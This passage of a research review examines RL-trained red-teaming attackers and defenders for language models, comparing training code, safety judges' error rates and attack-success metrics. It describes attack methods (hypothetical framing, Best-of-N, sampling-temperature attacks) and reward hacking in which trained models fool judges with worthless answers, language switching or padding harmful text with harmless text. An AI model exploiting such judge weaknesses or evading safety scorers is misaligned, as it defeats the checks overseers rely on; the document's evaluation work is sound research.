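When there are several rewards, the order of operations can change the advantages even if the rewards and their weights stay the same. Suppose four prompts earn attack rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and prompt-quality rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. AdvGRPO gives these rewards weights of 1 and 0.5. If the program adds the weighted rewards and then normalises the sum, the advantages are about +1.05, −0.95, +0.95 and −1.05, so the two successful prompts get almost the same credit. AdvGRPO instead normalises each reward first, adds them using the weights, and normalises again across the batch. If these four prompts were the whole batch, the advantages would be about +1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and −1.34, so the successful prompt with the higher quality reward would get three times the credit of the other.

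Clipping has no effect on the first step after the program collects new prompts. The model being updated is still the one that generated them, so every probability ratio is 1 and there is nothing to clip. A program that takes only one step per batch therefore never clips, whatever value of ε its paper reports. Bullwinkel and colleagues take two steps per batch and Tava takes up to 64, so although both report ε = 0.2, clipping has far more chances to affect training in Tava's program.

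The KL penalty is even easier to get wrong. Imagine an attacker that can write only two prompts, A with a probability of 0.8 and B with 0.2, while the original model writes each half the time. The penalty should push the probability of A back down. Training depends on the slope of the penalty, which measures how hard it pushes, and the slope depends on the code:

| How the program applies the penalty | Average estimate of the KL divergence | Average push against A |
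|---|---|---|
| Subtracts log(π/π_ref) from the reward | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Adds π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 to the loss, as GRPO does | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| Adds log(π/π_ref) to the loss | 0.19 | 0 |

In the last row, a small increase in A's probability raises the logarithm for A at a rate of 1.25 and lowers it for B at a rate of 5. Since A appears four times as often, the two effects cancel. The program would log a plausible KL value during training, but on average the penalty would not restrain the attacker at all. These figures assume that the current model generated the samples.

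A larger batch makes each update less noisy. Averaging over eight times as many independent examples cuts the random error by a factor of about 2.8. In GRPO, though, the effective batch can be smaller than the stated one, because groups whose rewards are all equal have zero advantage. Early in Tava's runs, only 39% of groups had any difference in reward, compared with 89% at the end. Tava's program skips an update if fewer than 64 prompts have a nonzero advantage. A program without this rule might make a full update from a handful of prompts.

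Training programs often use learning-rate warm-up, which means starting with a low learning rate and raising it. They do this because the Adam family of optimisers scales each weight's step by a running record of its past gradients, and this record is unreliable for the first few steps. Tava creates a new optimiser for every attacker update, so the record starts from scratch 24 times in each run instead of once.

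Here are the settings that the two papers give for the attacker when they also train a defender:

| Setting | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Tava |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Prompts per group | 8 | 16 |
| Steps on each batch of prompts | 2 | Up to 64 |
| Loss divided by | Tokens in the batch | 300 |
| Warm-up | First 10% of the run | First four steps of each attacker update |
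| LoRA rank | 64 | 16 |

The learning rates differ by a factor of 100. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because Bullwinkel and colleagues use a LoRA variant that multiplies the added weights by 16, whereas the usual formula gives a multiplier of 2 for Tava's settings. A reader who copied only the learning rate from one program to the other would get a very different update. Tava did not test the stabilising choices one at a time, so the runs show that the combination works but not how much each choice contributes.

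### What experiments in robot control established

Researchers ran into this problem in reinforcement learning before the method was used to red-team language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the algorithm that PPO was meant to improve on. Each implementation trained simulated robots with the same hyperparameters and five seeds. The table gives the average score and its standard error for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has one leg.

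| TRPO program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The OpenAI Baselines program scored lowest on HalfCheetah but had the highest average on Hopper, so no single correction would put the three programs on the same scale. The choice of TRPO program also affects how well a rival algorithm compares. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 2,201 ± 323, more than ten times the TRPO score from the same library. A paper could accurately report that comparison, or it could compare PPO with the original TRPO code, where PPO's lead is 262 points, less than the standard error of the difference.

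Henderson and colleagues recommend that a new implementation of a baseline should match the results of the original code. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) points out that they did not trace which implementation details caused the differences in results. Engstrom and colleagues did much of this tracing for PPO. They found nine additions in its standard implementation, including reward scaling, a declining learning rate and limits on the size of the gradient. They tested all 16 combinations of only four additions, because a full test of all nine required too much computation. Reward scaling, the declining learning rate and network initialisation each had a significant effect.

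They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without additions of this kind, using at least 80 trained agents for each average:

| Algorithm | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Humanoid, the usual PPO program, which includes the additions, beats plain TRPO by 38%. When TRPO has the additions too, it beats PPO by 28%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions often matter much more than the choice of algorithm, and most of the table supports this. On Humanoid, however, the algorithm still made a clear difference once both had the additions, and TRPO did better despite PPO's reputation as the stronger algorithm.

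Even clipping was less essential than it had seemed. Without it, PPO scored 831 on Humanoid and 2,371 on Hopper, close to the ordinary version, but about 13% lower than that version on Walker2d. In Schulman and colleagues' original experiments, PPO without clipping did worse on average than random behaviour. Engstrom and colleagues' unclipped version may have done so much better because they searched for a good combination of additions to use with it.

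These robots used small networks and received rewards throughout an episode, so the percentages are weak evidence about a language model that gets one score per prompt. Some of the nine additions, such as normalising the robot's sensor readings, have no obvious counterpart in text generation. But PPO libraries for language models also have to make choices about others, including reward scaling, gradient limits and learning-rate schedules.

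### One change, opposite effects

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) provides a recent example with language models. It presents AdvGame, an attacker-defender training method whose main version uses direct preference optimization (DPO). A judge compares two outputs, and training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The paper also includes a GRPO version, in which the judge scores each output.

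Paulus and colleagues' code can generate the training outputs with either the model's latest weights or a moving average of its weights from recent steps. They tried both options with each algorithm on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the resulting defender, so lower is better.

| Algorithm | Weights used to write outputs | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
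|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Averaged | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO | Latest | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | Averaged | 33.6 | 55.6 | 63.7 |
| GRPO | Latest | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

Averaging weights helps DPO and hurts GRPO. On WildJailbreak, DPO beats GRPO by 47 points when both use averaged weights, but GRPO wins by 27 when both use the latest weights. The choice of weights would therefore decide the winner even if a comparison followed the usual advice and held that setting constant. Paulus and colleagues sensibly compare each algorithm in its better setting, which leaves DPO ahead on all three benchmarks.

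Part of that remaining lead may come from how the judge scores outputs. When Paulus and colleagues had it score outputs separately for DPO, as it already did for GRPO, DPO's attack rates rose to 14.1% on HarmBench, 30.8% on WildJailbreak and 20.7% on DAN. GRPO's rates were 14.9%, 22.3% and 31.7%, which is about level on HarmBench, better on WildJailbreak and worse on DAN. Pairwise comparisons also made the GRPO defender safer but less useful, so the main GRPO results use separate scores.

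Another group would have trouble reproducing the weight average from the paper alone. Paulus and colleagues give a "decay rate" of 0.95, which usually means that the old average keeps 95% of its weight at each step, but their printed formula gives 95% to the newest weights. The usual reading averages over roughly 20 steps, while the formula keeps the average very close to the latest model. The large gap between averaged and latest weights suggests that the program follows the usual reading, and checking the public code should confirm whether it does. Paulus and colleagues also report that a small search over decay rates made little difference.

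### Does GRPO fail when attacker and defender train together?

In Paulus and colleagues' Qwen experiments, rewards fluctuated much more under GRPO than under DPO, and the defender's validation reward became erratic and declined. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who call AdvGRPO stable and effective, credit separately normalised rewards and a staged curriculum, in which the attacker trains alone before it meets a defender that can learn, with making the defender safer. The two experiments differ in many other ways:

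| Choice | AdvGame's GRPO version | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker at the start | Instruction-tuned model | Model already trained to attack |
| Attacker's task | Get harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused | Get harmful requests answered |
| Order of updates | Both models at every step | Ten steps for one model, then ten for the other |
| Reward | Scores from Qwen2.5-32B | Ratings from GPT-4.1, normalised separately |
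| Harmful training requests | WildJailbreak | AdvBench |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Batch size | 32 | 4 |
| Maximum length | 1,000 steps or 48 hours | 500 steps |

The difference in the attacker's task could easily affect stability. AdvGame's attacker also disguises harmless requests as harmful ones, so its defender must learn to recognize both kinds of disguise. In AdvGRPO the harmless requests reach the defender unaltered, which is a simpler problem. The order of updates could also affect stability. *MAGIC* (2026) also uses GRPO, but it freezes one model while it updates the other, so each learns against a fixed opponent for a while.

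Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three parts of their method, one at a time. They replaced separate normalisation with a weighted sum, switched between models after every step instead of every ten, or started with an untrained attacker. Training stayed stable in every case, so no single part is necessary for stability. They did not remove all three together, which would have come closer to AdvGame's set-up. Average attack rates rose with each removal. On WildJailbreak, for example, the rate went from 21.8% to 32.1% without the curriculum. However, the standard deviation across three seeds also rose, from 5.4 to 16.9 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

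"Stable" also means different things in the two papers. In the AdvGRPO ablation, the evidence of stability is that the defender kept giving helpful answers to harmless requests, whereas Paulus and colleagues looked at both models' rewards. By their standard, AdvGRPO is not entirely stable either, since Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the attacker's and defender's rewards fluctuated until they converged after about 500 steps.

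The final defenders differ less than the words "unstable" and "effective" suggest. Their raw scores are not directly comparable. The AdvGRPO paper took the rival scores from the AdvGame paper, but it reports a HarmBench attack rate of 18.8% for the unmodified Qwen model, while the AdvGame paper reports 31.6%. Comparing reductions from each paper's own baseline is a rough alternative. AdvGame's GRPO version cut the HarmBench rate by 53% and the WildJailbreak rate by 68%. AdvGRPO, with an attacker of the same size, cut them by 57% and 63%. AdvGRPO did better on DAN, with a cut of 35% against 13%. Different judges could distort these percentages too.

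How GRPO failed also depended on the model. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, their GRPO defender had lower attack rates than the DPO defender on HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN, but it answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training. On Qwen, the GRPO defender still answered 93.6% of these requests but was easier to attack than the DPO defender.

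So the AdvGame result is evidence against one GRPO program in one game, and Paulus and colleagues say that better settings or rewards might improve it. AdvGRPO shows that a different program can produce a good defender in a different game. Neither result shows whether GRPO itself is suitable. Running AdvGRPO's training code on AdvGame's task, with AdvGame's data and judge, would be a much better test. If training remained stable, the task alone could not explain the earlier trouble with GRPO in AdvGame.

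### Which results could survive a change of code?

A published difference between two methods can be real even if the training code affected their scores. Code that raises both scores by the same amount leaves the comparison unchanged. The comparison is distorted when the code helps one method more than the other, as averaging did for DPO, though a large enough difference between the methods may still remain.

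Some results have held up when the training code changed. CRT kept its big advantage in diversity over plain RL when Zhao and colleagues retrained both in another library. Diversity also collapsed under GRPO in a substantially different program. Tava's attackers lost more than a third of their variety despite a constant loss divisor, a much weaker KL penalty and a reward for success alone, so the collapse is unlikely to have come from a quirk of AdvGRPO's code. The evidence for rankings between specialised methods is much weaker, because the gaps are smaller and have sometimes reversed.

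To show that method A beats method B regardless of the code, researchers would need to train both in at least two independently written programs. They should give each method the same number of attempts at finding good settings, because a carefully tuned new method will often beat a baseline left on its defaults. They should also repeat the runs with several seeds to separate the effect of the program from chance. The claim is supported if A leads in every program and its lead is large compared with the variation between programs. PPO's supposed lead over TRPO fails this test on Humanoid, where it changes from +88 to −224 when both methods get the additions.

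Such a test takes a lot of compute for large models. Running two methods in two programs, with five learning rates and three seeds, requires 60 runs. At AdvGame's limit of 48 hours on 16 GPUs, those runs could take about 46,000 GPU-hours. GPT-2 attackers take far less compute to train, so CRT and DiveR-CT would be practical methods to start with. Zheng and colleagues have already compared these two methods and three others using a single PPO program, so differences in code don't affect the comparison. But testing whether the ranking depends on that program requires a second one.

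## What happens when papers use different reward models and judges?

Two groups could run identical training code and still report different success rates because their judges use different criteria for success. Hong and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier that takes only the target's response as input, and they counted an attack as successful if the estimated probability of toxicity passed a threshold. The HarmBench classifier, which Tava used for both training and evaluation, checks whether the response carries out a particular harmful request. GPT-4.1, which supplied AdvGRPO's training reward, grades responses against a written rubric. Human raters mostly check the automated judges, because labelling every response would cost too much.

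### Toxic text and useful compliance

A toxicity classifier measures whether an attacker can provoke offensive language, while a compliance classifier measures whether the attacker can get help with something harmful. For example, if a prompt asks for a message that tricks someone into revealing a bank password, a polite, convincing message would help a fraudster but contain nothing toxic. If the target model replies with an insult instead, the response is toxic but useless to the fraudster.

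Human raters need a rule for the cases in between. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety judges, the raters used a five-point scale and counted partial compliance as harmful. They judged willingness to comply rather than accuracy, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. The table shows how three of these rules are meant to classify possible replies, leaving aside any mistakes in applying them.

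| Reply to a request for help with fraud | Toxicity classifier | AdvGRPO's rubric reward | Raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult and no help | Success | About 0 | Failure |
| Polite, detailed help | Failure | Close to 1 | Success |
| Some help, with warnings and gaps | Failure | In between | Success |
| A detailed, relevant but harmless answer | Failure | Up to 0.5 | Failure |

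Researchers have not agreed on one of these definitions. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel et al., 2024) lists Llama Guard and Perspective as possible judges for the same task, although Perspective rates the toxicity of comments and Llama Guard checks for a broader range of unsafe content. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe that jailbreaking studies seldom state precisely what counts as success. Without such a definition, a claim that a judge is 90% accurate has no clear meaning.

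### How judge errors change a success rate

Once researchers have chosen a definition, they can ask how far an imperfect judge will distort the result. Let α be the true success rate under that definition. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true successes that the judge detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the average reported rate as

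$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two attackers each succeed 30% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of the successes of both. It wrongly counts 5% of the first attacker's failures as successes, and 25% of the second's. The expected measured ASRs are 30.5% and 44.5%, so the second attacker appears 14 points better because of false positives. Errors of this size can also reverse a ranking. If the first attacker's true rate were 40%, its expected measured ASR would be 39%, still below the weaker attacker's 44.5%.

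A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look easier to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two target systems that both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5, with a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASR under this judge is 0.60 for the first system and 0.46 for the second. These numbers imply a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. The judge errs equally often on both, but most of its errors are false positives on the first system and missed successes on the second.

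Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For the second attacker in the earlier example, the corrected rate is (0.445 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25), or 0.30. Using the first attacker's FPR would give 0.46, which is further off than the uncorrected 0.445. Researchers therefore need human-labelled successes and failures from each attacker. Even with 100 labelled failures, uncertainty about the FPR alone would leave the corrected rate uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction.

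The correction also becomes unstable as the judge approaches chance, because the denominator approaches zero. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a one-point error in the measured ASR becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

### How often do safety judges make mistakes?

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four widely used judges on 100 responses from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. Half were harmful by majority vote of three human annotators. A language model then rewrote the responses in other styles, including as stories, and new human labels agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time. The table gives each judge's rate of missed successes (the false negative rate, or FNR) and its FPR. The "reported" columns apply the formula to an attacker with a true success rate of 30%.

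| Judge | FNR, original | FPR, original | Reported ASR | FNR, stories | FPR, stories | Reported ASR, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.22 | 42% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 29% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 22% | 0.70 | 0.04 | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 37% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 42% |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 38% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 31% |

The reported rate on the original responses ranges from 22% to 42% depending on the judge. Rewriting the responses as stories lowers the HarmBench figure by 13 points and raises the Llama Guard figure by 5. Differences of this size could explain why the AdvGRPO and AdvGame papers report different HarmBench scores for the same unmodified Qwen model, though other differences in the evaluations could too. With only 50 responses in each class, one changed verdict shifts an error rate by two points, so the small gap between Llama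 Guard and WildGuard is weak evidence of a real difference.

When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original set, classified every harmful response as safe. A judge that fails to recognise harm can therefore lower the measured attack success rate and make the target look safer than it is.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges perform much worse under attack. Its 6,642 human labels cover responses from four open-weight models to five kinds of attack based on 100 HarmBench requests. On a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, the four judges were often close to chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests was about 45%, compared with 83% on Eiras and colleagues' original set.

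The choice of responses probably explains much of this gap. The raters saw only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and kept the harmless responses that a classifier is most likely to mislabel. The near-chance results therefore apply to difficult cases and probably understate accuracy across all the responses an attacker elicits.

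According to the paper's counts, the raters considered 1,437 of the 6,642 responses in the same selection harmful, or 22%, so almost four in five of StrongREJECT's positives in the sample were false. The paper's percentages are reversed, with 78% harmful, but it also describes the number of responses as falling from the lowest harm rating to the highest, which fits the counts.

False positives especially affected Best-of-N, an attack that tries many slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the response most likely to count as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested but the lowest after correction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its positives that humans confirm. This removes false positives but does not restore successes the judge missed. Both attackers in the 30% example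 would get a corrected rate of 0.27.

Humans cannot always give a clear answer either. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports an audit in which two of its authors labelled 240 responses and settled their disagreements. They found 132 responses clearly harmful or clearly safe, and the other 108 ambiguous or partly compliant. On the clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (77%). These figures are probably lower than they would be on an ordinary sample, because the audit deliberately included many responses on which automated judges disagreed. But a yes-or-no judge has to count a partly compliant response as either harmful or safe, and two papers could report quite different rates if their judges count such responses differently.

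### Why reinforcement learning makes the errors worse

An audit measures a judge's error rates on a fixed set of responses, but RFT changes the responses the judge has to classify. Suppose a classifier always mistakes one odd kind of harmless reply for a harmful one and makes no other false positives. If 2% of the untrained attacker's failures produce this reply, the false positive rate is 2%. Training rewards the prompts that elicit the reply, so they become more common. If the reply eventually makes up 30% of failures, the false positive rate is 30%, even though the classifier has not changed. An evaluation that uses the same classifier counts that 30% of failures as successful attacks.

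Figures from *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) show why an audit before training is not enough. The HarmBench classifier counted 4.3% of the untrained attacker's development attacks as successful. If the classifier is at least as likely to accept a true success as a failure, its false positive rate on those responses cannot have been much above 4.3%. After 24 attacker updates with a co-trained defender, it counted 83.7% of attacks against the original defender as successful. The false positive rate on these new responses could be low or very high, because the earlier limit no longer applies and the 83.7% figure is compatible with either.

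Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's errors training will exploit, using mathematics problems rather than red teaming. They used GRPO to train a small model, with a language-model judge as its only reward. Some of the judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which the model writes each such pattern before training by the judge's false positive rate on it, and predicted that training would first exploit the pattern with the largest product.

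In a step with 256 answers, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes 20% of the time receives about two rewards. A pattern that appears in only 0.5% of answers but passes 90% of the time receives about one. The first should spread sooner, although the judge is much better at rejecting it. The product of frequency and pass rate correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 of the main runs that had any exploitation, while the FPR alone identified it in six.

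A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether training would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges, with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. Training on hard problems exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the other accepted it on 13%.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, a false positive is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage, as it would a single genuine success. Red teaming a well-defended target creates similar conditions, so we can reasonably infer a similar risk. But exploitation could be harder in red teaming, because the attacker must get another model to write the answer that fools the judge, whereas the mathematics model wrote it itself. Lyu and colleagues also had to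 fine-tune their model to produce the worthless patterns before reinforcement learning began. Without this fine-tuning, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps.

A stronger judge may help. *RLSR* (2025), another paper on reinforcement learning with model judges, reports that models quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but that GPT-4o was resistant. However, a judge does not have to be large. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation of xVerify, an answer checker with half a billion parameters that almost never accepted the worthless patterns.

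### Evidence from red-teaming attackers

The clearest evidence of reward exploitation in RFT is still the false positives that Hong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues saw with toxicity and hate-speech classifiers. Rubric judges have also needed safeguards. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the prompt score to zero when headings, numbered lists or code blocks suggest that the attacker is answering the harmful request instead of writing a prompt for the target, which they call a common failure in multi-turn training. They also give the defender no reward if it answers an English request with more than 30% of its letters in a non-Latin script, because switching languages was an easy way to evade the scorer.

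The evidence about nonsensical or incomplete text is less direct. CRT's gibberish penalty and AdvGRPO's coherence score suggest the researchers expected nonsense to earn rewards, but they do not show how often it would. Tava's validity check tests an attack's length and whether it opens with a refusal, so it would not reject a nonsensical prompt of ordinary length. The program may also shorten a long response to fit the HarmBench classifier's limit of 2,048 tokens, in which case the classifier receives only part of the response.

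Chouldechova and colleagues cite a direct example from outside RFT. Huang and colleagues tested an attack that varies how the target samples its output, and their judge marked some responses as harmful although they contained only unknown-word or end-of-text markers. Huang and colleagues removed these responses before calculating the ASR. Training an RFT attacker on that judge would presumably have rewarded it for producing more of them.

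*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tests GCG-REINFORCE, an attack closer to RFT. It uses reinforcement learning and a judge's scores to find text to append to a request, but does not train an attacker model. On the resulting responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge separated harmful from harmless text no better than chance. Across several attacks, human raters did not find clearly more harm in the responses StrongREJECT had accepted as optimisation continued. They labelled only those responses, so the total number of genuine successes could still have grown.

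In Tava's experiments, the strategies that training favoured may reflect the target's weaknesses, the classifier's mistakes, or both. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 63% of the 5,616 successes near the end of training. Tava acknowledges that the classifier's preferences may have contributed. Eiras and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because the HarmBench classifier missed more harmful responses and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones when the responses were written as stories. However, a target can answer a fictional prompt without writing a story, so this finding may not apply to the responses in Tava's experiments.

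In the follow-up, Tava found that training attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 5 to 16 points more often than others. The advantage also appeared when the defender stayed frozen, so the defender's adaptation cannot fully explain it. Because the same classifier judged every attack and Tava collected no human labels, it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the target and how much from the classifier. Human labels for successful attacks with and without the opening would help separate the two.

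### Would one shared judge solve the problem?

A shared judge removes differences in definition and threshold. If its TPR and FPR are also the same for both attackers, the formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_1]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_2]=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$$

Any judge that is better than chance then ranks the attackers correctly on average, but the measured gap between them shrinks. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.25, a true lead of 10 points appears as 6.5 points.

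The error rates are unlikely to be equal. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an evaluation in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. Errors can also differ by attack method, since nonsensical suffixes may lead the target to produce confused, made-up answers that judges wrongly accept. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judge accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target, so a judge's accuracy on one combination was weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

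With RFT, the comparison is especially unfair if one attacker trained on the shared judge and the other did not. Training both on that judge is fairer, but one method may still exploit its mistakes more quickly. Diversity collapse makes such mistakes matter more. If an attacker relies on a single prompt, as Lee and colleagues' plain RL attacker nearly did, and the classifier misclassifies the responses to it, almost the whole score is false.

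A judge held out of training still misses any mistakes it shares with the reward model, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found many mistakes that judges share. When every other judge was wrong about a response, three of the judges were right only 17%, 23% and 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem.

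Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method. For RFT, the labels should come from the finished attacker's output. The simplest procedure is to label a random sample of the successes that the judge counted and another of the failures. If *P* is the share of counted successes that humans confirm and *M* is the share of counted failures that they reclassify as successes, then

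$$\alpha=P\cdot\mathrm{ASR}+M\cdot(1-\mathrm{ASR})$$

This avoids dividing by a small number when the judge is poor. For the attacker with a reported rate of 0.445, *P* would be about 0.61 and *M* about 0.05, which gives the true rate of 0.30. With 100 labels in each sample, the estimate would be accurate to within about five points, so 400 labels would be enough to show that most of the 14-point lead in that example was false.

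## What do the success and diversity scores count?

Even if judges never made mistakes, success rates from two papers might not be comparable, because each rate depends on what the researchers count as a goal, how many attempts they allow and how they combine the results. Diversity scores depend on similar choices, and different measures can rank the same two attackers in opposite orders.

### What a success rate estimates

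If one attack scores 0.65 and another 0.40, these numbers only describe what happened in two particular tests. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that to conclude from them that one attack is better, we must treat each score as an estimate of an underlying probability, and the two probabilities must be worth comparing. In their drug trial analogy, a new drug isn't shown to be better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the standard treatment. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

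For an attack, the underlying probability depends on the population of goals, the criteria for success, the conditions (such as the attacker's access to the target) and the rule for combining several attempts at one goal. The combining rule is easy to overlook. Suppose researchers try three prompt templates on ten goals. Template A works on four goals, B on three others and C on two more. The same 30 results then support four success rates:

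| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 30% |
| Success of the best single template | 40% |
| Share of goals where at least one template works | 90% |
| Share of goals where every template works | 0% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use the name "Top-1" for the 40% rule and others use it for the 90% rule. The 40% figure probably overstates success on new goals if the researchers picked the best template using the same ten goals. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strictest rule to measure reliability. An attack that works on 90% of independent attempts succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time. A developer worried about a single harmful answer would care more about the 90% rule in the table.

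### How repeated attempts raise the score

If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a 1% chance becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. The attack is no more effective per attempt in either case. A judge's false positives accumulate in the same way.

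The formula applies to one goal, and an average over many goals can behave very differently. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5% in every row below.

| How success varies between goals | Success within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Every goal has a 5% chance | 34% |
| Half the goals have a 10% chance, the rest none | 28% |
| One goal in 20 always succeeds, the rest never do | 5% |

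A reader cannot convert a one-attempt success rate into an eight-attempt rate without knowing how the probability of success varies between goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's success probability as unknown and uses a beta distribution to model how these probabilities vary between requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed up these quantities. Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their own attack, which varies how the target samples its output, and 0.31 for GCG, which searches for text to append to a request. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps on each request and then generated one response. For their own attack, they generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and used a scoring model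 to choose the best one for the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 does not show that the new attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using text from different steps of its search.

They then reran the experiment to see how much the sampling settings themselves contributed, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, which make the output more random. The rate of at least one success in 49 attempts, however, rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and even a 3% chance per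 attempt gives a 78% chance of at least one success in 49. On the smaller 7B model, the single-response rate rose more clearly, so temperature can also make individual attempts more effective.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues gave a simple baseline about as many attempts as the jailbreaks it had been compared with. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreaks, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline that sent the original request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to this model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 0.88, with an uncertainty of 0.04, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

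The 0.83 and 0.88 come from different judges, so the difference between them means little. The baseline requires control over the target's temperature, which users of an ordinary chat website do not have. Some of the requests were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten in the political category a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test. Llama 2 is also an old model. Despite these limitations, a paper that allows its attack 50 attempts needs to show that the attack beats 50 attempts with the original request.

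Researchers can make results easier to compare by recording every attempt. If a goal has *k* successes in *M* recorded attempts, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

For a goal with *k* successes in *M* attempts, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) calculates the chance that *N* attempts drawn at random from the *M* include at least one success. It averages this chance over goals to get a success rate for any *N* up to *M*. With one success in 20 attempts, the chance for *N* = 8 is 40%. If papers published *k* and *M* for every goal, readers could compare their results at the same number of attempts.

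This estimates the benefit of repeated attempts only if the attempts differ. If an attacker always produces the same prompt and the target always gives the same answer to it, eight attempts are equivalent to one. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends dividing the number of distinct responses per goal by the number of attempts and reporting the median. A value near 1 means that almost every attempt produced a new response.

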